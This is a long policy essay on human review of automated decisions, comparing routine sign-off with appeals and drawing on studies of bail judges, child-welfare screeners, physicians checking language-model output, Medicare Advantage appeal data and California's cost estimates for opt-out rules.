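Human review can mean routinely checking automated decisions before they take effect or hearing appeals against them, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. If Ruth's state asks a caseworker to approve every fraud score before the software stops a payment, the caseworker works through hundreds of files, most of them correct, and usually has only the information the software used. If Ruth appeals, a reviewer opens one file that somebody has already disputed, and may also have a letter from the hotel listing the weeks she worked. Routine checkers miss a large share of errors and often add new ones. Appeals look much more effective, since insurers in one large American programme overturn about four in five of the denials that people contest. But people contest only about one denial in nine, and nobody knows how many of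 the others were wrong.

### Checking every output

Most policies on human oversight assume that routine checking works. Besides the 20 policies on "solely" automated decisions, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* counted 14 that rely on an official's discretion to depart from the software, and seven that require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word. Green inferred three things these seven seem to require: that the reviewer can disagree with the software, understands how it works, and weighs other information instead of depending on the software.

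Most of the research Green then reviewed suggested that people can't provide this oversight. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people the software would release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green's larger worry was that human sign-off makes a bad system look safe and leaves a junior employee to take the blame for it. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use the software.

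The most careful measurement of officials at work came after that 2021 survey, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges went against 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

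It is hard to tell whether those overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. To estimate this, the economists used the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges released many more people than others, so their cases helped to show how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would probably have behaved. The economists could then estimate how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They kept the share the same because a lenient judge would otherwise look unskilled merely for releasing more people.

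On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. The comparison holds the number of people released constant, so a judge who releases more risky defendants must also jail more harmless ones.

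This is strong evidence against routine checking, but it is weak evidence about hearings. The judges generally made up their minds from the report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes and the judge typically asked no questions, so defendants had little opportunity to add anything useful.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, at least in one direction. Screeners take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the tool miscount some inputs, so for more than a year screeners sometimes saw scores that were wrong, usually by a small amount. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with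 what screeners did on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. The county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. So the screeners were finding real problems despite the faulty scores.

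Screeners were less good at protecting families whom the tool had wrongly flagged. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66 percent of all calls with that label and 57 percent of the calls that carried it by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since screeners investigated about 45 percent of calls overall and the recalculated score is only the tool's estimate of risk. People who claim a right to human review have usually been wrongly flagged rather than wrongly overlooked, so the 57 percent is more relevant to Ruth than the more encouraging result.

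*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

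Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the same researchers have since updated their result. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies of generative AI and extracted the data, covering 420 papers by 26 October 2026. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

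If Ruth's agency gives its caseworkers a good tool, they will probably make better decisions than they did without it. But if the tool is better than the caseworkers, asking them to sign off on its output may make the decisions worse than the tool's alone. These findings are averages over very different tasks, including creative ones, and the results varied enormously. The researchers also checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the shortfall has appeared in two sets of studies that barely overlap, so newer AI does not seem to have removed it.

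### Catching a language model's mistakes

Checking a language model's answer differs from checking a risk score because the model also gives fluent reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this fluency worsens automation bias, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

Medical researchers can plant errors and count how many doctors catch. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported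 that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

The White House proposed training as a remedy for automation bias. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors got the model's ordinary advice and scored 84.9 percent on average. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations, and those doctors averaged 73.3 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not eliminate automation bias.

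ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends more on the doctors than on the software. Newer models mainly change how often a reviewer meets an error. A system that is nearly always right could be harder to check, because the reviewer has good reason to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that came close to this situation. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

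Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The trial is outdated as a measure of what language models can do, but it remains a clear example of people adding little to a model that was better than they were and losing much of what it offered.

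In hiring, the error may be a bias that shows up only across many applications. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for interview, with four minutes for each set of résumés. The researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality and varied the signs of their race. Without AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. These participants could compare candidates side by side, so an employee who signs off on one rejection at a time would have even less chance of noticing the pattern.

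The newest systems are agents that carry out many steps and leave the reviewer a long record to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, which found that people missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that judged its review process by asking reviewers how well it worked could therefore easily be misled.

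Evidence from benefits offices is thinner. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions. Accuracy also mattered in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot. Trust in chatbots helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Sceptical people and those with better digital skills coped better with wrong answers.

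### What appeals overturn

The largest American figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's Medicare coverage. Nearly all members need the insurer's advance approval, known as prior authorisation, for some kinds of care. The health research organisation KFF analysed the latest full year of data in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7 percent. People appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

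The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave up a post they have reported, or suspend an account. They can complain to the platform and to an independent dispute body. In the law's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, a blogger who tabulated the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, puts the share at about four in ten, though a few large platforms dominate that total and platforms don't all count complaints the same way.

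Neither set of figures separates decisions that software made from decisions that people made. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the Medicare data don't show which ones. The figures are therefore better evidence of how appeals work than of how often software is wrong.

Overturn rates can also include cases that nobody reviewed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff saw the disputed content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of those. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform had sent nothing to review, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting those cases would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent, although nobody had judged whether the platform was right in them. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned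 by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gave a rate of more than three-quarters for an earlier period, and that figure seems to include defaults. The centre's decisions are also not binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried them out, so some people who won may still be locked out of their accounts.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the refusals that people appealed, reversing about 380,000 and upholding about 90,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. From these figures alone, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98 percent, if none was.

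People who appeal are not a random sample. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which pushes the overturn rate above the true error rate, but people with a great deal to lose may appeal even a weak case, which pushes it down. KFF's figures for the government's own Medicare programme, where far fewer services need prior authorisation, show how much the overturn rate can vary. The last column below multiplies the two before it to give the share of all refusals reversed on appeal.

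| Refusals | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Overturned, of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Government Medicare, all services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Government Medicare, ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Government Medicare, hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
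| Government Medicare, medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

No simple formula converts an overturn rate into an error rate. People rarely appealed refusals of medical equipment but usually won when they did, whereas they often appealed refusals of ambulance transport and usually lost. This would make sense if only people with strong cases appealed equipment refusals. But Kaiser's plans don't fit that pattern, because they had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest overturn rate of any large insurer. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and insurance staff may disagree less to begin with.

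An overturned decision was also not necessarily a mistake when the insurer made it. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the required paperwork. If a doctor adds a missing test result on appeal, the insurer's refusal of the original request may have been reasonable, even though the patient needed the appeal. Conversely, a reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the software will uphold a wrong decision, which will then appear in the statistics as correct.

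To learn the error rate, somebody has to recheck decisions that nobody contested, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. A random sample is enough. Suppose Ruth's agency stops payments to 1,000 people, of whom 100 appeal and 80 win. Auditors then recheck a random 100 of the other 900. If they find 10 mistakes, the agency probably made about 170 in all, an error rate of 17 percent. If they find 60, it probably made about 620, an error rate of 62 percent, even though the overturn rate is 80 percent in both cases.

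### Who appeals, and who doesn't

In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that were appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS Health. The overall rate has risen since 2019, when it was 7.5 percent. Insurers report only totals for each Medicare contract, so the figures can't show whether poorer or sicker patients appeal less often. This is a serious gap, because those patients would be hurt most by not appealing.

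The European figures at least show where people file. Appeals Centre Europe received more eligible disputes from France and Belgium than from Germany, which has a larger population than either. Belgium had the most per head, followed by Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia. People have to complete the centre's forms in one of seven languages, which presumably discourages some of them, but language can't explain the whole pattern, since neither Lithuanian nor Slovak is among the seven. The centre credits organised groups for its busiest month, March 2026, when it received nine times as many eligible disputes as in April 2025. It had also begun to accept new kinds of dispute in the meantime, so the increase surely doesn't mean that the platforms' decisions became nine times worse.

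Many people never learn that they can appeal. MLex reported the centre's complaint that platforms make only weak efforts to tell users about their rights. Others may be afraid to appeal because platforms can suspend people for appeals they consider junk. Maynard found that platforms do this far more often than they suspend people for junk reports.

When one group appeals more often than another, human review can produce unequal outcomes even if the software treats both groups equally. In a hypothetical case, software wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two towns. In one town, which has a legal aid office, 30 of them appeal, and in the other only 10 do. If reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors they see, 76 people in the first town and 92 in the second remain wrongly refused. Both towns are still better off than they would be without appeals. But if the agency also uses successful appeals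 to decide which faults to repair, it will be quicker to repair those that affect the first town, and the gap may widen.

Wrong decisions in a person's favour are even less likely to come to light, because someone who receives a payment by mistake has no reason to appeal. Content moderation is unusual because other users can contest a decision to leave a post up. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed such decisions, it overturned 63 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of decisions to remove a post. In most systems for benefits, credit or hiring, nobody can contest a decision in someone else's favour, so appeal records show only the errors that went against the person concerned.

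### When review works

Unlike most routine checkers, the Allegheny screeners could check the facts for themselves. They had the details of the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct information when the tool was miscounting it. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started later would do as well, a question that matters to any agency whose experienced caseworkers are retiring.

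Independent information also seems to explain why a few judges beat the bail algorithm. They used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way as their colleagues, but in a survey they gave more weight to facts the algorithm didn't consider, such as mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. An agency would struggle to identify the more accurate judges from their CVs, because they had about as much experience as the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

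An appeal can supply this kind of information, because the person affected often knows things that aren't in the file. An appeal without it is of little use. More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts to Appeals Centre Europe, but the platforms so rarely sent the relevant content that the centre could review fewer than 150 of the disputes. It overturned the platform's decision in 35 percent of those. Everyone else whose case it decided received a default ruling, and many wrote to the centre in frustration.

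An explanation from the software is a weak substitute for independent facts. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but this comparison was between experiments that may also have differed in other ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that in Allegheny County, a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to look at the original records.

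Reviewers also need authority, and formal permission to disagree may not be enough. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed what judges did even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that following the recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. A caseworker who keeps paying Ruth despite a high fraud score has no such protection if Ruth turns out to be lying. The caseworker may therefore stop the payments, even if she doubts the score and is free to override it.

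Reviewers need more time when the output is harder to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more when its answers are harder to verify independently. A caseworker can compare two wage figures in a minute, but finding out whether someone meant to deceive the agency may take several phone calls. Neither the bail study nor the child-welfare study varied the time available, so they can't show how much is enough. A decision made before a five-minute hearing probably doesn't get enough time.

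The evidence on feedback is weaker, and some of it is discouraging. Bail judges hear about defendants who commit crimes after release, but they can never learn that someone they jailed would have behaved well. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after handling the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These judges' accuracy did not detectably improve. A regular report on the outcomes of all of a reviewer's overrides would give her a fairer sample than the cases that happen to shock her, but neither the bail study nor the child-welfare study tested such a report.

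Reviewers are helped most directly by knowing which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a more recent model than the one in the Pakistani trial. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group of doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The doctors saw all of these cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The warnings were also automated, and if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, doctors would see a green light beside a wrong answer.

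An appeal can also signal an error, and it can include facts that another model reading the same file could not provide. An agency could send its reviewers the cases that claimants contest, the ones where independent checks disagree with the software, and a random sample of the rest. It could also give people and software different parts of the task. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work this way, although this too was only a difference between experiments. At Ruth's agency, the software might compare the wage records while a caseworker phones her to ask about the mismatch instead of rechecking the records.

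## What does a human alternative cost, and when is it not feasible?

A caseworker who phones Ruth about a mismatch in her wages might spend half an hour on her case. If the agency owes the same call to everyone whose payments the software stops, it may need a new department. The cost objection came up as soon as the Blueprint was released, when The Hill's *White House releases ‘AI Bill of Rights’ blueprint* noted that companies would pay more for human content moderation than for automated moderation. Other objections are that people could not make some decisions in time, however much money was spent, and that some human routes would leave people worse off. Most of these objections are much stronger against an opt-out or a human in the loop than against an appeal.

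### Volume and staffing

The cost of human review and the number of errors it corrects depend heavily on who gets a review, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose software issues 100,000 denials and 10 percent of them are wrong. Of the 10,000 people it wrongly denies, 20 percent appeal, and of the 90,000 it rightly denies, 5 percent appeal. Each review costs $60. Reviewers correct 80 percent of the wrong denials they see and never reverse a right one. The first row of the table shows the result. The second row changes only the share of wrongly denied people who appeal, raising it to 40 percent. In the third, the agency reviews every denial without waiting for an appeal.

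| Policy | Reviews | Total cost | Corrections | Cost per correction | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on appeal | 6,500 | $390,000 | 1,600 | $244 | 8,400 |
| Review on appeal, when 40% of the wrongly denied appeal | 8,500 | $510,000 | 3,200 | $159 | 6,800 |
| Review of every denial | 100,000 | $6,000,000 | 8,000 | $750 | 2,000 |

Appeals are a cheaper way to find errors than universal review because 31 percent of the people who appeal have a good case, compared with 10 percent of everyone the software denies. But appeals leave most errors uncorrected. Moving from appeals to universal review would cost another $5.61 million and correct another 6,400 denials, or about $877 for each extra correction. Persuading more of the wrongly denied to appeal would cost $75 for each extra correction, plus whatever the agency spends on persuading them. That is the lowest figure in the example,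 but it may be optimistic because a clearer notice would also attract more people with weak cases. If appeals doubled among both the wrongly and the correctly denied, each extra correction would cost $244, which is still less than under universal review.

Most importantly, the example leaves out the harm an uncorrected denial does. If a wrong denial costs Ruth a month's benefits, it probably harms her by more than $877, in which case even universal review might be worth its price. But the agency pays for the review, and for Ruth's benefits if she wins, while Ruth bears the harm of an uncorrected mistake. An agency that looks only at its own budget would therefore find almost any review too expensive. The example also leaves out the time people spend appealing, the cost of notices and training, and the value of discovering a faulty rule such as Michigan's wage averaging.

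More accurate software makes review look like worse value because each correction costs more. If only 1 percent of the denials were wrong and nothing else changed, a correction would cost about $1,930 on appeal and $7,500 under universal review. There would be fewer wrong denials to find, but each would harm the person denied as much as before.

Sixty dollars may also be too little for a formal appeal. In Nevada, a state employee reviews the hearing in an unemployment appeal and writes a decision, which took three hours on average, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* (2024). At an assumed $50 an hour for pay and overheads, each decision would cost $150, and a correction in the example would cost $609 instead of $244. The 6,500 appeals would require about 11 full-time employees for a year. Spending three hours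 on every denial would require about 167.

Human appeals can also fall behind when demand jumps, as they did in Nevada. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* reported that the state had more than 10,000 unprocessed appeals in June 2024. At three hours each, they would take one person about 17 years. The backlog came from the pandemic and has since subsided, so it doesn't prove that the state can't staff human appeals in normal times. But job losses come in waves, and an agency that staffs its appeals office for an average year will fall behind when claimants most need it.

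Careful review for everyone who asks is not feasible on the largest systems. If a person spent one minute on each of the 165 million appeals that users in the European Union made to online platforms in two years, the platforms would need roughly 760 full-time reviewers in total, which large companies can afford. At Nevada's three hours per review, they would need more than 130,000. A sensible response is to match the depth of review to the stakes, as the Blueprint suggests, with a minute for a deleted joke and a few hours for the loss of a livelihood.

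### California's estimate

California has tried to estimate the cost of such duties across its economy. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules that let people opt out of some uses of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Firms must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* that an early and much broader draft of the ADMT rules would cost businesses $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. They assumed that each firm would need four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days. At a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour, that comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per firm. They didn't know how many firms used such technology, so they averaged three scenarios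 in which the rules applied to 25, 50 or 100 percent of the 52,326 firms under the state's privacy law.

The assessment's cost estimate mainly covers building things such as notices, request forms and links to existing privacy systems. It has no separate allowance for employees to decide cases by hand after people opt out. CMC (2024), in a critique posted by the California Chamber of Commerce, called the assessment's costs "seriously understated", partly because it thought the rules would reach more firms. It also noted that the figures left out the effects of how consumers and businesses would respond.

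The regulator then narrowed the rules, which now apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only when a firm uses it for a significant decision about someone. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported that a May 2025 revision would save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64 percent. That estimate covered the whole package, which also includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* argued that the costs, which it put at $1.2 billion, still outweighed the benefits.

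The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* lowers the estimated ten-year cost of the package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The ADMT rules account for $447.7 million of the final figure. The original $835 million estimate for these rules covered a single year, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The original yearly estimates add up to between $2.0 billion and $3.1 billion over ten years, so narrowing the rules seems to have cut their cost by about four-fifths.

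Almost all of that saving came from California exempting most firms from its rules. The original scenarios covered about 30,500 firms on average, and the final estimate is 5,233, a number that rests on the regulator's own "knowledge and expertise". The ten-year cost per firm is now about $86,000, well inside the $64,000 to $101,000 range implied by the original figures, so compliance did not become noticeably cheaper for the firms still covered.

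California's official estimate of benefits doesn't help settle whether its rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) are worth their cost, because it puts no dollar value on letting someone avoid or challenge an automated decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates $282 billion of benefits over ten years, against $4.8 billion of costs. All of those benefits come from preventing cybercrime, and the agency attributes them to the audits and risk assessments.

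The rules let a firm reduce staffing costs by replacing the opt-out with an appeal to a person who can change the decision. Many firms will probably prefer this, because someone who opts out needs a human decision even if the software would have approved them, whereas people rarely appeal an approval.

### Decisions that take seconds

Neither an opt-out nor a human in the loop is realistic for decisions that must be made within seconds. When Ruth pays for groceries, her bank's software has a second or two to judge whether the payment looks fraudulent. No employee could review it in that time, and if Ruth opted out, she would have to wait at the till until one did.

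A fallback may still work. The bank can block the payment automatically, text Ruth at once, and have someone ready to release it when she calls. Even if a decision takes only a second, its effects can last a week, and a person can step in at any point in that time. The bank can also make the automatic step as mild as possible, for instance by holding one payment instead of closing the account.

Round-the-clock human cover is expensive for a small organisation. Keeping one person at a desk takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. A large bank could easily absorb the cost, but a small lender might have to share a service with others, and would then need to authorise the shared staff to release payments.

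A human alternative is least feasible when the harm is done before anyone can react, as when a car's software fails to brake. People can test such a system beforehand and compensate victims afterwards, but neither is a human alternative to the decision. Very few decisions about benefits, jobs or housing are like this. Software may screen Ruth's job application in a second, but the hotel she applied to would lose little if the answer took a day. Organisations that claim urgency should have to show what harm a delay would cause.

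### Fraudsters who choose the weaker route

If caseworkers are easier to fool than software, fraudsters will opt out. In another illustrative case, 20 of 1,000 claimants are committing fraud. The software catches 90 percent of the fraudsters it examines, and caseworkers catch half. Without an opt-out, 2 fraudsters go undetected. If 10 fraudsters and 49 honest claimants opt out, caseworkers miss 5 fraudsters and the software misses 1, so the number undetected triples to 6, even though only 59 people used the human route.

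An agency can address this by keeping some checks for people who opt out of a decision by software. Ruth could prove her identity at an office instead of through the app, and a caseworker could still compare her wages with her employer's records. In the example, 17 percent of those who opt out are fraudsters, compared with 2 percent of all claimants, so extra checks on the human route would find far more fraud per hour of work. But 49 honest people would go through those checks too. If the checks are slow or humiliating, the agency has broken the promise not to disadvantage people for opting out.

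An appeal creates less risk. The software has already flagged the claimant, so the reviewer knows what to look for, and the agency can ask for evidence before it pays.

California's regulator dropped a planned exception to the opt-out right for security, fraud prevention and safety. It reasoned that the appeal option and a firm's power to refuse fraudulent opt-out requests gave businesses enough protection. But that power may not help when a fraudster makes a genuine request in their own name, because the firm may have no grounds to call the request itself fraudulent. The firm would then have to rely on the appeal option or on ordinary checks.

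### Contests with a fixed number of places

Suppose a hotel has one vacancy for a cook, and its screening software rejects Ruth because it misreads a date on her résumé. By the time a manager agrees that the software was wrong, the hotel has hired Ben, and it can't give Ruth the job without dismissing him, though he did nothing wrong. The same problem arises with university places, subsidised flats and research grants. A late reversal either takes something from a person who relied on having it or gives the person who won the appeal only an apology.

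Much of this problem is about timing. If the hotel tells applicants about rejections before it makes an offer, and allows three days for complaints, correcting Ruth's date requires only one more interview. In a larger contest, the organiser can hold some places back. A city that lets 500 flats a year, and where five appeals usually succeed, could keep five flats in reserve until the appeals are over. Those flats would stand empty for a few weeks while other families wait. If there will be another round, the winner of an appeal can go to the top of the next list.

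Human review is harder when applicants must be compared with each other. If software scores 2,000 applicants and a caseworker scores the 40 who opted out, nobody knows whether her 70 means the same as the software's 70. The city could check whether she is more generous by having her score 100 of the software's applicants without seeing the software's scores. At $60 each, that would cost $6,000. It could instead let the caseworker correct the facts in a file and then run the software again. This keeps the scores comparable but doesn't help an applicant who thinks the scoring rule itself is unfair.

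Every successful appeal in a contest takes a place from someone else, often someone who didn't know they could appeal. An organiser that finds an error in one file should therefore check the others for the same error before it reallocates a place.

### When the human route is worse

People can be slower, less accurate and less fair than software. The 2024 federal rule on agencies' use of AI made some allowance for this by letting an agency waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship.

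The worked example assumed that reviewers never reverse a right denial, but suppose they wrongly reverse 10 percent of the right denials they see. If they review only appealed denials, they correct 1,600 old mistakes and make 450 new ones, so total errors fall from 10,000 to 8,850. If they review every denial, they correct 8,000 and make 9,000, so total errors rise to 11,000. At these appeal rates, hearing appeals reduces errors as long as reviewers wrongly reverse fewer than about 36 percent of the right denials they see, while reviewing every denial reduces errors only if that rate is below about 9 percent. The risk of new mistakes is therefore a serious objection to reviewing every denial but a fairly weak objection to hearing appeals.

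An organisation that wants to withdraw an opt-out because the human route is less accurate or less fair should first compare the two routes on similar cases. Suppose caseworkers get 12 percent of opted-out cases wrong, and software gets 8 percent of the other cases wrong. The human route may still be more accurate for the people who chose it, because they may have opted out when their circumstances didn't fit the form, and the software might have got 20 percent of their cases wrong. To find out, the organisation could run the software on a sample of the opted-out files, without acting on the results, and have an independent auditor examine the cases where the software and the caseworker disagreed. It could check fairness in the same way, by testing whether each route treats similar people from different groups alike.

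Slowness is easier to deal with, because people can decide for themselves whether to wait. If Ruth reads in the notice that the software usually takes two days and a caseworker nine, she can decide whether the caseworker is worth the extra week. She can't make that choice if the agency doesn't know its own waiting times.

### A two-tier service

Even a small shortage of staff can make the wait for a human so long that people no longer have a real choice. If 100 people opt out each week and the staff can handle 95, then after a year 260 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue waits almost three weeks. After two years, the wait is more than five weeks. Many of those waiting are likely to be people who could not realistically use the automated system, such as those without a smartphone.

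A human alternative costs more per person as more people choose the software. An office that costs $1 million a year costs $10 per person if it serves 100,000 people and $200 per person if it serves 5,000. Managers will be tempted to close it, although the 5,000 may be the people who need it most. The agency could instead give the same employees several jobs, so that they serve people who opt out, hear appeals and handle cases the software can't process. It could also set a maximum wait and hire enough people to meet it, which means paying for some idle time in quiet weeks. Or it could keep paying claimants while they dispute a decision to stop their benefits, though it would lose money on those who turn out not to qualify.

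Companies have their own reasons to keep people available. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, introduced an AI customer service agent, laid off workers and paused hiring, according to Customer Experience Dive. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, changed course, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company was recruiting again so that customers could always talk to a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him admitting that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality".

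Klarna continued to use automation. By November 2025, its AI agent was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski told investors. The company has since put more emphasis on people. *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue* (Mukherjee, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Siemiatkowski said a growing share of the staff would be supporting customers. He has also told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna should offer a human connection to everyone who wants one, and that customers are very satisfied with the human agents it hires itself. In November 2026, *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (International Business Times UK, 2026) still cited Klarna as an example of rehiring, alongside Ford, which had recruited experienced engineers.

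Klarna's experience suggests that a company can automate most of its customer service and still pay for a human option, and that removing people has costs that don't appear in the wage bill. The evidence comes mostly from Siemiatkowski, who has an interest in presenting both the savings and the reversal as successes. Customer service also differs from review, because an agent who explains a refused purchase may have no power to approve it. Klarna's customers can shop elsewhere, but Ruth can't take her unemployment claim to a competitor, so her agency is under much less pressure to answer the phone. That is an argument for giving her a legal right to a human alternative, which a shopper might not need.

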